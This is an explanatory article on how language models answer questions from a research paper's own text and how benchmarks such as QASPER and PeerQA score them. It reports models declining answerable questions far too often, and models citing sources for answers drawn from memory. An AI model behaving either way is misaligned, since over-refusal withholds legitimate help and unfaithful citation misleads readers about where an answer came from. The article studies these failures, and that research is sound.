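# Answering questions from a research paper's own text: how models are kept to the source and how their answers are checked

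## What it means to answer only from a paper

In document-grounded question answering, a program receives a text and a question and has to answer from that text. For research papers, the program gets one paper and one question, and its answer may use only what is in the paper. The program today is usually a large language model, a system that learned to produce text by predicting the next word across a huge collection of web pages, books and articles.

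The restriction helps readers compare papers. Someone reviewing forty trials of a drug needs to know what each one found, and an answer about one trial that includes findings from the others makes the comparison unreliable. *ResearchQA* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing systems) for this kind of use, ranks the traceability of every claim above fluent prose.

But a model can also answer from parametric knowledge, which *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) defines as what a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model can state such knowledge without seeing any document, and sometimes its training text included the very paper in question. A correct answer therefore does not show that the model used the text it was given.

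The reader wants a grounded answer, which is one where the supplied paper supports every claim that carries information. The passages, tables or figures that support a claim are its evidence. A greeting needs no evidence because it carries no information. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fails a whole answer if even one informative claim is unsupported.

### Supported and true

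A fictitious paper reports a trial in which 240 patients took a new drug for high blood pressure for twelve weeks. The trial had a single arm, meaning that every patient took the drug and none took a placebo (a dummy pill) for comparison. The average upper reading fell from 152 to 140, and 36 patients dropped out. The paper concludes that the drug lowers blood pressure. Two years later, other researchers run a larger trial and find that patients taking a placebo improve just as much as those taking the drug. The drug does not work, but nobody could learn that from the first paper.

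Two properties of any claim about this trial now come apart: whether the paper supports it, and whether it is true.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the paper** | The trial enrolled 240 patients. | The drug lowers blood pressure. |
| **Not supported by the paper** | Chemists first developed the drug for migraine. (They did, but the paper never mentions it.) | Half of the patients took a placebo. |

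Faithfulness is the degree to which the supplied text supports an answer's claims. Factual accuracy is whether a claim is true, regardless of the supplied text. The table's rows show faithfulness and its columns show factual accuracy. A faithful answer can repeat a mistake in the text, and it should when somebody asks what these authors concluded. The remark about migraine is a more awkward case, because it fails at the task even though it is correct and may interest the reader.

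*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines support in a way that a person can apply. A claim *s* is attributable to a set of source passages *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P, s". The person checking the claim has to read it together with its question. If the answer to a question about enrolment is "240", they test the full sentence "The trial enrolled 240 patients".

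Their guidelines tell raters to ignore whether the source is correct, so raters judge whether the source supports an answer separately from whether the answer is true. Even a small unsupported addition makes an answer fail. In one example, the document dates the opening of the New York subway to 1904, and the system answers "late 1904". The subway did open that October, but the answer fails because "late" isn't supported by the document.

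Rashkin and colleagues asked their raters to flag any source that takes expert knowledge to judge, such as a table of the chemical reactions in the Krebs cycle, and excluded flagged ratings from the scores. Many research papers also take expert knowledge to judge. The definition still applies to these papers, but the evidence that ordinary raters can use it with fair agreement does not extend to them.

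### How the paper reaches the model

A model usually receives a paper's text in one of two ways. In the full-text setting, it gets the whole paper in its input. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a separate program selects the passages most relevant to the question and gives the model only those. In *SCIDQA*, Singh, Sarkar and Cohan (2024) tried both on machine-learning papers. For retrieval, they cut each paper into short, slightly overlapping pieces, ranked them with BM25, and gave the top few to the model. BM25 is an old, reliable formula that ranks a piece higher when it shares words with the question, especially rare ones.

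Each route can fail in a different way. Suppose the number of dropouts in the blood-pressure trial appears only in a note under a table. A ranking formula may well leave out that note, and the model's input then lacks the answer even though the paper contains it. Giving the model the full text avoids this problem but makes the input long, and Augenstein reports that models are less faithful to long contexts than to short ones.

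Researchers also run closed-book tests, in which the model gets the question without the paper, so any correct answer comes from memory or luck. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) uses this test to filter out questions that a model answers correctly without the passage, since they can't show whether a model has read it. When the researchers simply had a language model write new passages and questions, the filter ruled out between 19% and 39% of the questions.

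The simplest way to keep a model to the paper is to tell it to use only the paper. One instruction in Jacovi and colleagues' collection tells the model to answer from the supplied context and adds, "Do not rely on external knowledge or sources." Other versions tell the model what to do when the text doesn't contain enough to answer the question, usually to reply that it does not know.

### The knowledge it takes to read

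No model could literally answer only from a paper, because understanding the paper takes outside knowledge, including knowledge of English. Suppose the question is whether the blood-pressure trial compared the drug with a placebo. The paper may never use the word "placebo", so the model has to know what "single-arm" means to answer no. To give the dropout rate, it has to divide 36 by 240 and get 15%. Singh and colleagues describe scientific question answering as drawing on the paper and "some background knowledge".

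Answering only from a paper requires separating the knowledge a model uses to understand the text from the knowledge it uses to supply content. Older research on entailment, the relation in which a claim follows from a passage, had to make the same distinction. NIST's *6TH TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2010* (2010), the rules of a competition run by the American standards institute, defines a text as entailing a claim if a person reading the text would typically infer that the claim is most likely true. This definition is looser than logical proof and openly assumes background knowledge. Under the rules, the claim may follow from the text and that knowledge together, but not from the knowledge alone.

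Easy cases are clear under this condition. The answer "The trial had no placebo group" meets it because it follows from the paper's word "single-arm" and general knowledge of how trials work. "Chemists first developed the drug for migraine" fails because it relies only on outside knowledge.

It is not enough to require that a claim could not be established without the paper. Suppose a paper reports that its patients had high blood pressure, and the claim is that they had a raised risk of stroke. The claim passes this test because we need the paper to know that these patients had high blood pressure. But the link between high blood pressure and stroke comes from general medical knowledge, so a reader who cited the paper for a finding about stroke would be misusing it.

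Rashkin and colleagues list a similar puzzle, in which a document gives the running times of three films and the system adds them up to 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The addition is harmless, but the system also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, which is a fact about the world, though a very familiar one. For such cases, Rashkin and colleagues give raters a journalist's rule of thumb, which is to imagine having written the source and ask whether the answer represents it accurately. That would probably exclude the stroke claim as well. Jacovi and colleagues are stricter still in one grading instruction, which forbids world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial".

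No sharp rule determines whether an answer comes only from the paper, and two careful people will disagree about some answers. A faithfulness score therefore depends partly on what its makers count as faithful, so scores from different studies are hard to compare even when they have the same name.

### Three ways outside content gets in

Knowledge that supplies content can replace what is in the paper, add to it, or fill a gap.

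Replacement requires a knowledge conflict, a disagreement between the supplied text and the model's parametric knowledge. A model asked what the blood-pressure paper concluded may remember the later trial and answer that the drug has no effect, which is true but is not what the paper concluded. Augenstein notes that models often ignore a supplied text that conflicts with what they learned. She also reports that such conflicts are rare in documents that real searches return, and that artificial test sets exaggerate their importance. Conflicts may be more common with research papers than with most documents, since part of a paper's purpose is to contradict earlier results.

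A model can also misstate a paper when it draws only on the paper's text, for instance by writing that 36 patients improved when 36 dropped out. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls this an intrinsic hallucination, meaning that the model misrepresents material from the document. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the document does not contain.

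Most additions are extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues had people examine one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, some written by journalists and the rest by four systems of the time. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination, most of them extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. Those figures are out of date as a measure of models, but one pattern has held up better: the systems pretrained on the most text also had the largest share of additions that were true. Additions therefore become harder to notice as models learn more. In an example from outside the rated sample, one of those systems correctly supplied the year 2016 for a London election that the article left undated, but invented a candidate called Zac Goldwin in the same sentence.

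Whether it is a fault to add a true statement that isn't in the source depends on the task. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers, but favored allowing such additions because background knowledge can make a summary better. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also accepts that they may improve a summary. But someone who asked for the contents of one paper cannot check the addition against that paper, and may credit the authors with it.

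Answerability is whether a paper contains enough information to answer a question. Suppose a reader asks whether blood pressure stayed down after patients stopped taking a drug, but the trial ended at week twelve and nobody measured it afterward. The right response is abstention, which means declining to answer because the paper lacks the answer. A model that has read about many similar drugs can easily produce a plausible figure instead.

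In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how often models answer a question when the passage they are given doesn't contain the answer. They paired each question with a passage that answers it and a second version with the key fact removed or blurred. They gave both versions to 39 models, with instructions to use only the passage, not to guess, and to reply "I don't know" if the passage was insufficient. Thirty-five of the models answered without the evidence more often than they declined to answer with it. Gemma-4-31B, one of the better ones, answered 23% of the questions whose passage no longer held the answer and declined 7% of those it could have answered. Qwen3.6-27B answered 28% of the unanswerable questions when it replied directly and 57% when it reasoned step by step first.

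All thirty-nine models sometimes gave the correct answer when the passage no longer contained it, and in most model families the larger models did so more often. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were answering from memory. Some of those answers may instead be good guesses from what was left of the passage, and the count leaves out wrong answers that came from memory. The passages were also short and mostly from Wikipedia, and the models had at most 70 billion parameters, well below the strongest commercial systems. Because every model was told to answer only from the passage, the experiment cannot show how much that instruction helps, but it is clearly not enough to keep models to the passage.

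### Supported but not used

"Faithfulness" has a second meaning in this literature that is easy to confuse with the first. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and also helped cause the model to make it. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document containing that fact. The model surely knew the answer already, so it may have answered from memory and then looked for something to cite, which they call post-rationalisation. The output would be identical if the model had used the document. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations lacked this causal link.

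Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test whether an answer came from the source or from the model's memory by altering the source. For the blood-pressure trial, the method would change 240 to 420 throughout the paper and repeat the question. An answer of 420 would then have come from the paper, and an answer of 240 from memory. They tested six small and medium-sized models from 2024 on general-knowledge questions with retrieved passages. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory. The four largest models attached citations to nearly all of the claims from memory.

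The figures call for some caution because they depend on how far the false date is from the real one. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. A model might read the genuine passage correctly and fall back on memory only when an edited date looks absurd. Still, an answer that came from the paper must have support there, but that support doesn't prove the answer came from the paper. For a reader who wants to know how many patients enrolled, the difference matters only when the model's memory and the paper disagree.

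### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers evaluate grounded answering by comparing a system's output with a reference that people prepared. Sometimes a person makes the comparison, and sometimes a model judge (a language model prompted to grade another model's answer) does. Some methods check the answer one claim at a time, while the oldest scores only count overlap between the answer and the reference.

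Suppose experts mark four paragraphs of the blood-pressure paper as the evidence for an answer, and a system selects five paragraphs, three of which are among the experts' four. Precision is the share of the system's selections that are right, here 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the right paragraphs that the system found, 3/4 = 0.75. A system could reach perfect recall by selecting the entire paper, or high precision by selecting one safe paragraph, so researchers combine the two in F1, which is high only when both are high:

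F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 can also be calculated over the words of an answer, but it works less well there. If the reference is "240 patients", the answer "204 patients" has the wrong number but scores 0.5 because it shares one word of two. "Two hundred and forty people" has the right number but scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

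## QASPER: questions written from the abstract and answered from the full paper

QASPER is a dataset of 5,049 questions about 1,585 research papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*. Researchers were still testing new systems on it in late 2026.

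QASPER's question writers did not know the answers to their questions, unlike those for many older datasets. Dasigi and colleagues recruited 25 regular readers of NLP papers, let them search for papers that interested them, and showed them only the title and abstract. The writers then asked questions that the abstract did not answer but the rest of the paper probably would. They had not seen 94% of the abstracts before. Some questions, such as "What datasets do they use?", would suit almost any paper in the field, but in a sample of 200, two thirds applied only to the paper at hand.

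A separate group of 51 people answered the questions using the full paper, including its figures and tables. They first decided whether the paper answered the question. If it did, they marked the smallest set of paragraphs, figures or tables that contained the answer, and gave a short answer. About 52% of the answers are extractive (made of words copied from the paper), 24% are abstractive (written in the annotator's own words), and 14% are yes or no. For the other 10%, annotators marked the question as unanswerable.

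When the evidence is all text, 55.5% of answers rely on more than one paragraph, and no single section holds most of the evidence. A few answers have no evidence because the annotator inferred a "no" when the paper didn't mention what the question asked about. Another careful reader might have marked those questions unanswerable.

Annotators agreed 90% of the time on whether a question was answerable, but their answers were less reliable. Dasigi and colleagues checked 100 questions that several people had answered and judged 75.8% of the answers correct. Since 98% of these questions had at least one correct answer, the researchers gave nearly every test question several reference answers and scored a system on its best match with any of them. A system can therefore score well with a correct answer even when one annotator was wrong, but it can also score well by matching the wrong answer.

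### Scoring by shared words

QASPER has two scores. Evidence-F1 compares the paragraphs, figures and tables that a system selects with those that the annotators marked. Answer-F1 compares the words of the system's answer with those of the reference answer.

One question in the dataset is "How is the text segmented?", and the reference answer is "dividing documents into chunks before processing". Suppose a system answers, "They split each document into smaller pieces first." The answer is right, but it shares only the word "into" with the reference, because "document" and "documents" count as different words. The system's answer has eight words and the reference has six, so precision is 1/8 and recall is 1/6:

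F1 = 2 × (1/8) × (1/6) / (1/8 + 1/6) ≈ 0.14

The answer "dividing sentences into chunks before processing" is wrong, but it scores 0.83 because five of its six words match.

Some real answers also score low despite being correct. Dasigi and colleagues looked through 67 answers that had scored below 0.10 and found that four were correct. Extra words also lower an answer's score. In an example from *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), the reference is "Sweden", and "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40. In the same study, one model was given three different answering prompts on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. Its average F1 ranged from 18.7 to 52.9 and was highest with the prompt that asked for terse answers.

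Other comparisons also suggest that word-overlap scores are a weak measure of correctness. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) reports a correlation of at most 0.45 between F1 and human judgments of answers, while every model judge in the study reached at least 0.65. In *RPC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ROUGE-L, a related word-overlap score, on questions about computer science papers. A small model called Monkey had the highest ROUGE-L, but model judges gave it 17 out of 100 for correctness. GPT-5 had a lower ROUGE-L and a correctness score of 69.

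Word overlap is more reliable for comparing the same model under different conditions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) measures how much models' scores drop when a question is split across a conversation. The average drop was 4.1 points under F1 and 3.8 under a model judge, and the two measures agreed closely across setups. A model's style probably changes little between the two conditions, so most of the penalty for style cancels out. When two different models are compared, a gap of a few points on QASPER may reflect only how they phrase their answers.

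### The first baseline

Most language models of 2021 could process only 512 or 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), far fewer than a research paper contains. Dasigi and colleagues therefore used the Longformer-Encoder-Decoder (LED), which takes up to 16,000 tokens, enough for the full text of 99% of QASPER papers. Its encoder processes the question and the paper, and its decoder generates the answer. To limit computation, LED relates each token of the paper mainly to its neighbors, while it relates the question's tokens to the entire text.

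LED was trained on two tasks at once. It had to produce the answer, which could be "Yes", "No" or "Unanswerable", and label each paragraph as evidence or not. The second task was partly meant to help with the first, and it raised Answer-F1 slightly, from 32.8 to 33.6.

People scored 60.9, about 27 points higher. The gap was larger for evidence, where the best version of LED scored 39.4 and people scored 71.6. These experiments excluded questions that needed a figure or table.

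The human figures are lower bounds on human performance. Dasigi and colleagues took questions with at least three reference answers and scored one answer against the others as if a system had produced it, so a person had fewer references to match than a system did. The annotators were also practitioners, and experts in the subject of each paper would probably have done better. Answer-F1 also gives people, like models, a lower score when they word the same answer differently.

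LED scored low largely because it had trouble finding the right passage. When the researchers gave it the paragraphs that annotators had marked, its score on extractive answers rose from about 30 to 54. UnifiedQA-large, a question-answering model that could not process whole papers, scored 67 with the same paragraphs, above the human score of 59. LED also answered "Unanswerable" too often. Among 55 of its worst answers to questions with an extractive or abstractive reference answer, about a third were "Unanswerable".

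McDonald, Tsan and colleagues (2022) addressed the search problem in *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend* with a system that extracted the text from the PDF, ranked the passages by relevance, and answered from the top one alone. With unanswerable questions excluded, it scored 40.2, and a retrained LED given the full text scored 33.0.

### From GPT-4 to 2026

Two years later the order had reversed. *Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) compared several ways of getting models to answer questions from whole documents with evidence. On 100 QASPER questions, GPT-4 scored 68 when it read the full paper and cited paragraphs as it answered, and 56 when it saw only two retrieved paragraphs. The sample is small, but GPT-4 was already above the human lower bound.

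Buchmann and colleagues also dropped Evidence-F1 for QASPER because they considered it too rigid. A paper may state the same fact in its introduction and its results, and a system that cites the introduction loses credit if the annotator marked only the results. Buchmann and colleagues instead used a smaller trained model to check whether the cited paragraphs supported the answer, and it matched human labels on QASPER 83% of the time.

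By that measure, 76% of GPT-4's answers had support in the paragraphs it cited. The researchers then read the 50 answers from an older model, GPT-3.5, that the checker had rated worst. They found the cited evidence insufficient for 46 of them, though the answers themselves were often correct. QASPER answers tend to contain several facts, and the model would state them all but cite evidence for only some, even though the rest had support elsewhere in the paper.

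In *ScholarStack* (2026), a team at Alibaba ran the company's Qwen3.8-Max on 1,428 QASPER questions. The table shows the model's Answer-F1 beside the scores from Dasigi and colleagues. The results are only roughly comparable because the newer run covers nearly the whole test set, while the 2021 experiments excluded questions about figures and tables.

| | Extractive | Abstractive | Yes/no | Unanswerable | All |
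|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED, question only (2021) | 5.9 | 7.4 | 66.4 | 66.7 | 22.5 |
| LED, full paper, trained on both tasks (2021) | 30.0 | 15.0 | 68.9 | 45.0 | 33.6 |
| People (lower bound) | 58.9 | 39.7 | 79.0 | 69.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, full paper (2026) | 66.0 | 27.0 | 69.5 | 92.0 | 61.5 |

Qwen3.8-Max scores level with people overall, but its results vary widely by answer type. It is well behind people on abstractive answers, where the score is also least reliable, since even people reach only 39.7 when compared with one another. On yes/no questions, it scores only three points more than LED did in 2021 without the paper, even though it is a 2026 model and had the full text. It may have lost some points on questions where the annotator answered "no" because the paper didn't mention something, while the model called the question unanswerable.

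Models are still weaker at identifying evidence than at answering. Qwen3.8-Max reached an Evidence-F1 of 60.2, against 71.6 for people, though some of that gap may come from the rigidity that Buchmann and colleagues describe. Retrieving passages instead of supplying the full paper lowered the model's Answer-F1 from 61.5 to 56.1.

But the full text does not help every model. *VELD-QA* (2026) covers long documents of many kinds, and five of the nine models it tested did worse with all the pages than with the three that a search program ranked highest. Only GPT-6 Astra and two Claude models clearly gained from the whole document. Even the best results with all the pages were 2.3 to 4.8 points below what models scored when given exactly the right pages. The corresponding gap for LED on extractive answers was more than 20 points, so finding the right text is still a problem, but a considerably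 smaller one.

### Harder questions about whole papers

With QASPER scores near the human reference, researchers have built harder tests. *ELAIPBENCH* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has 403 multiple-choice questions on 137 artificial intelligence papers. An answer counts only if it includes every correct option and no wrong one. In one example, a wrong option may well be true but the paper doesn't support it, so a model relying on general knowledge could choose it. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, got 39.95% right, and GPT-5 got 38.7%.

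Those scores are low partly because question writers had to revise any question that at least one of three small models answered correctly. The final set therefore leaves out most questions that such models can easily answer.

Dai and colleagues describe the human score of 48.14% as what experts achieve within 20 minutes, but by their own labels that figure should be 21%. They had a person answer each question from the paper, and labeled it easy if the person was right within 20 minutes, moderate if the person was right but took longer, and hard if the person was wrong. There were 85 easy, 109 moderate and 209 hard questions. The 48.14% includes both easy and moderate questions, (85 + 109) / 403, but only the 85 easy ones were answered correctly within 20 minutes. Because the labels depend on whether the person was right, people score 100% on the easy and moderate questions and zero on the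 hard ones by definition.

No model got more than 1% of the hard questions right, which is lower than random guessing should score. Either the wrong options mislead models very effectively or some of the official answers are doubtful. A second person had reached the official answer to every question, but did so using excerpts chosen by the question's writer.

On ELAIPBench, most models did worse when they reasoned step by step. Dai and colleagues read a sample of 30 wrong answers. In more than half, the model had reached the correct answer and then changed it while rechecking. In others, the model had answered from prior knowledge instead of the paper.

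Results on RPC-Bench are more encouraging. Chen and colleagues took the questions from reviewers' comments on papers and the answers from the authors' replies, and annotators checked that the final paper contained the information needed to answer them. GPT-5 did best, scoring 68.2 out of 100 for correctness and completeness combined. Chen and colleagues also report a score of 37.5, which is the first score multiplied by a rating for conciseness, so the drop is due to padding, not errors.

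Locating material is still hard for newer models. *SciDocBench* (2026) tested 13 of them on 496 tasks involving scientific documents, and their average scores were lowest for locating parts of a document (46.5) and extracting structured information (51.2). In *ResearchQA*, eight models from 2025 and 2026 scored nearly the same on answer quality but differed clearly in the evidence they cited.

### Reading or remembering

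None of these scores rules out the possibility that a model recalled answers from its training instead of finding them in the paper. QASPER's papers, questions and answers are all public, so a recent model may have been trained on all three.

Tests that withhold the paper suggest at first that memory contributes little. LED scored 22.5 with only the question, mostly by guessing "yes", "no" or "unanswerable", and scored 5.9 on extractive answers. In *EGT-KG* (2026), five small language models averaged 13.3 with the question alone and 15.9 with passages retrieved from a pool of 281 papers.

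Question-only scores are weak evidence of how much memory contributes when a model has the paper. A model given only "What datasets do they use?" can't tell which paper the question is about, so it can't answer even if it remembers that paper well. When the model has the full text, the title and abstract may be enough for it to recall what it learned about the paper in training.

QASPER's questions can also test a model's memory. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained the content of documents into a model, asked it QASPER questions without the papers, and used Answer-F1 to measure how much it had retained. When the paper is supplied, a high Answer-F1 is usually taken as a sign of good reading instead.

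Evidence-F1 does not settle the matter either, because a high score is compatible with the post-rationalisation that Wallat and colleagues describe.

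## PeerQA: recognising that a paper does not contain the answer

*PeerQA* (Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych, 2025) collects 579 questions that peer reviewers asked about 208 papers. Peer reviewers assess a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. Unlike QASPER's question writers, who had read only the abstract, they read the whole paper, and they often ask about things they could not find or follow. The papers' own authors answered the questions and declared 112 of them unanswerable from the paper. These 112 are realistic tests of abstention, because an expert reader wanted to know something and an author confirmed that the paper doesn't contain it.

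About 90% of the questions concern machine learning or NLP papers, and the rest come from fields such as geoscience and public health. Baumgärtner and colleagues started with every sentence in the reviews that ended in a question mark. A language model rewrote each one to make sense outside the review, and the researchers removed rhetorical questions, questions about typos and anything the model had garbled. That left 12,546 questions. The researchers emailed the papers' authors and got answers to 579.

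The authors answered from the published version, while the reviewers had read an earlier draft. A question is therefore answerable if the authors revised the paper in response, or if the reviewer missed something already in the draft. It may be unanswerable because the authors replied to the reviewer without adding the reply to the paper. For answerable questions, the authors could highlight the sentences containing the answer and write a short answer in their own words, though many did only one of the two.

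### Scoring a model that can decline

In PeerQA's answerability test, a model gets a question and text from the paper, and has to answer or reply "No Answer". The test uses 383 answerable and 112 unanswerable questions. It leaves out another 84 that had no marked evidence, or had evidence that the researchers' PDF software failed to extract.

Suppose a reader asks ten questions about the blood-pressure trial, and the paper answers eight of them. The other two are whether blood pressure stayed down after treatment ended and how the drug compares with a placebo. Three systems might respond as follows.

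| | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions declined | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines everything | 0 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 20% | 0.17 |
| Answers everything | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.44 |
| Tries to tell them apart | 6 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 70% | 0.60 |

The first system gets both unanswerable questions right and never makes an unsupported claim, but nobody would want to use it. The second system gets all eight answerable questions right, and it has the highest accuracy only because most of the questions are answerable.

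Baumgärtner and colleagues use macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for answering and one for declining. The third system answers seven questions, six of them answerable, so its precision is 6/7, its recall is 6/8 and its F1 for answering is 0.80. It declines three questions, one of them correctly, so its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 for declining is 0.40. The average is 0.60. A system that always answers or always declines gets zero for one of the two F1 scores.

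Macro-F1 does not measure whether the answers are correct. If the third system gave the wrong number of dropouts, its score would stay the same, so researchers have to measure correctness separately.

### Answering too often or declining too often

Baumgärtner and colleagues found that every model they tested tended either to answer too often or to decline too often. The table shows their results for models given the full paper, and those for Qwen3.8-Max, which the *ScholarStack* team ran on the same questions in 2026. The two percentages for Qwen3.8-Max are calculated from the accuracy and F1 scores that the team published.

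| | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions declined | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 6% | 0.49 |
| Command-R | 75% | 40% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 67% | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38% | 77% | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 83% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (2026) | 75% | 63% | 0.66 |

The older models' refusals were very little help in identifying unanswerable questions. GPT-3.5 declined 380 of the 495 questions, and only 24% of those were unanswerable. Since 23% of all the questions are unanswerable, it would have done almost as well by declining at random. Of the questions GPT-4o declined, 29% were unanswerable.

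Failure to find the right passage doesn't fully explain these refusals. When the researchers gave GPT-4o only the paragraphs that each paper's authors had marked as evidence, it still declined 55% of the answerable questions. Some of those paragraphs may make little sense without the rest of the paper, in which case declining was reasonable.

Qwen3.8-Max did clearly better than GPT-4o overall because it answered 83 more of the answerable questions, though it declined four fewer of the unanswerable ones. Its accuracy of 72% is below the 77% that a program would get by answering every question. The same model scored 92 on QASPER's unanswerable questions, so PeerQA's seem to be harder to recognize. One likely reason is that reviewers usually ask about something the paper discusses, so the text contains material that looks like an answer. Ten of the 22 questions from biomedicine and social science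 were unanswerable, and Qwen3.8-Max recognized none of them with the full text. The sample is tiny, but the result is a poor sign for readers outside computer science.

Whether a model tends to answer too often or refuse too often also depends on the test. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that leading models could answer and altered the question or its source text. Some changes made the question unanswerable, while others were slight enough that a careful reader could still answer it. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it refused more than 60% of those it could have answered. No leading model in the study scored above 80% on both answering and refusing, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning improved the results.

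GPT-4o made the opposite error on questions about diagrams in scientific papers, often answering when it should have declined. In *Can Multimodal Foundation Models Understand Schematic Diagrams?* (2025), it recognized only 35% of the unanswerable questions, against 85% for human experts. Gemini-2.5-Flash recognized 88% but scored just 57% to 72% on the four main types of question. The prompts may partly explain GPT-4o's reversal, since Muhamed and colleagues gave models a set of refusal codes to choose from, which probably made refusing seem more acceptable. How often a model declines on one test is therefore weak evidence of how often it will decline in a different application.

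### Retrieved passages and the full paper

Baumgärtner and colleagues also compared answers based on retrieved paragraphs with answers based on the full text, which averages nearly 12,000 tokens. In this experiment, models could not decline to answer, and a model judge rated each answer's correctness from 1 to 5 against the author's answer.

Most of the models did better with less text. GPT-3.5 scored 2.97 with twenty paragraphs and 2.71 with the full paper, and Mistral fell from 3.24 to 2.98. A version of Llama-3 that accepts longer inputs held up on this measure, but its answers had less support in the marked evidence. GPT-4o was the exception, scoring 3.55 with twenty paragraphs and 3.57 with the full paper. The weaker models did better with the search program's selection than with the full paper even though the selection was incomplete. Its top ten paragraphs included on average only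 about two thirds of those the authors had marked.

GPT-4o's score fell from 3.57 to 2.71 when the researchers asked it to cite paragraphs from the full paper as it answered. The prompt also imposed a strict format and asked for as few cited paragraphs as possible, so citing may not be the only cause of the drop.

By 2026, a strong model did better with the whole paper. On the answerability test, Qwen3.8-Max had a macro-F1 of 0.656 with the full text, 0.627 with twenty retrieved passages and 0.606 with ten. The numbers behind those scores suggest why:

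| Input to Qwen3.8-Max | Answerable questions answered (of 383) | Unanswerable questions declined (of 112) | Input tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passages | 242 | 79 | 1,864 |
| Twenty passages | 260 | 76 | 3,481 |
| Full paper | 286 | 71 | 12,577 |

With fewer passages, the model declines more questions, both answerable and unanswerable. If the search program misses the passage that contains the answer, the model is right to decline given what it has seen, but the test counts this as a mistake because the paper does contain the answer. A system that works from retrieved passages can accurately report only that those passages don't contain the answer, which is very different for a reader from being told that the paper doesn't.

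Giving the model the full paper uses nearly seven times as many input tokens as giving it ten passages. *ScholarStack*'s own system extracts facts from a paper in advance and retrieves those. It scored 0.613 with 1,350 tokens per question, slightly better than ten ordinary passages but worse than the full paper.

Retrieval is especially weak when an answer needs several passages. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) found that a search for similar text turns up at least one relevant passage far more reliably than it turns up all of them. Their questions combined facts from several news articles, and the problem may be milder within one paper. In PeerQA, 30% of questions have evidence in more than one place, but Baumgärtner and colleagues found no consistent difference in performance on them. Papers often include the same information more than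 once, so a single passage may be enough.

### Telling a model not to make things up

The obvious remedy for a model that answers too often is to tell it not to guess. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested such an instruction on four of the smaller commercial models. They inserted invented facts into Honoré de Balzac's novels, so that the models could not know the answers from training, and asked about facts in the text, conclusions that follow from it, and things it never mentions.

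The standard prompt asked for the most logical answer that the text supports. The stricter prompt told the model to say so if the text did not mention something and not to assume anything, and it ended with "Don't make it up." Because the stricter prompt both allowed the model to decline and warned it against guessing, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The stricter prompt made a large difference only for ChatGPT-5-mini. Its score on questions about absent information rose from 74.1% to 89.8%, but its score on facts stated in the text fell from 96.4% to 90.3%. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 4.5 points on absent information and lost less than one point on stated facts. The scores of Gemini-2.5-flash and Claude-4.5-haiku barely changed.

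Ebrahimzadeh and Salili use "faithfulness" for the score on questions about absent information, and they point out that a model would get 100% by refusing every question. One of their tests, in which they clustered ten facts around the middle of a very long text, came close to this. Under the standard prompt, ChatGPT-5-mini found six of the ten facts and got eight of ten questions about absent information right. Under the stricter prompt, its faithfulness rose from 80% to 100%, but it found none of the facts.

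That was a single quiz on a text of 272,000 tokens, more than twenty times the length of an average PeerQA paper. ChatGPT-5-mini did much better on texts below about 100,000 tokens, so the instruction would probably do less harm with a single paper. But novels lack the tables and technical terms that make papers hard to read.

The same weakness affects any measure that only penalizes unsupported claims, including faithfulness in its usual sense, because a refusal contains no claims to penalize. Jacovi and colleagues guard against this in FACTS Grounding by disqualifying answers that evade the question.

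### Authors know more than their papers contain

PeerQA's reference answers, written by each paper's own authors, are an awkward standard for grounded answering, even though authors know their papers better than a hired annotator could. Baumgärtner and colleagues examined the 80 lowest-scoring GPT-3.5 answers from a run in which the model received exactly the paragraphs that the paper's authors had marked. They judged 43.75% of these answers correct, and found that these had lost points for being wordier than the author's answer or for phrasing it differently. Another 12.5% were right but lacked details that the author had included.

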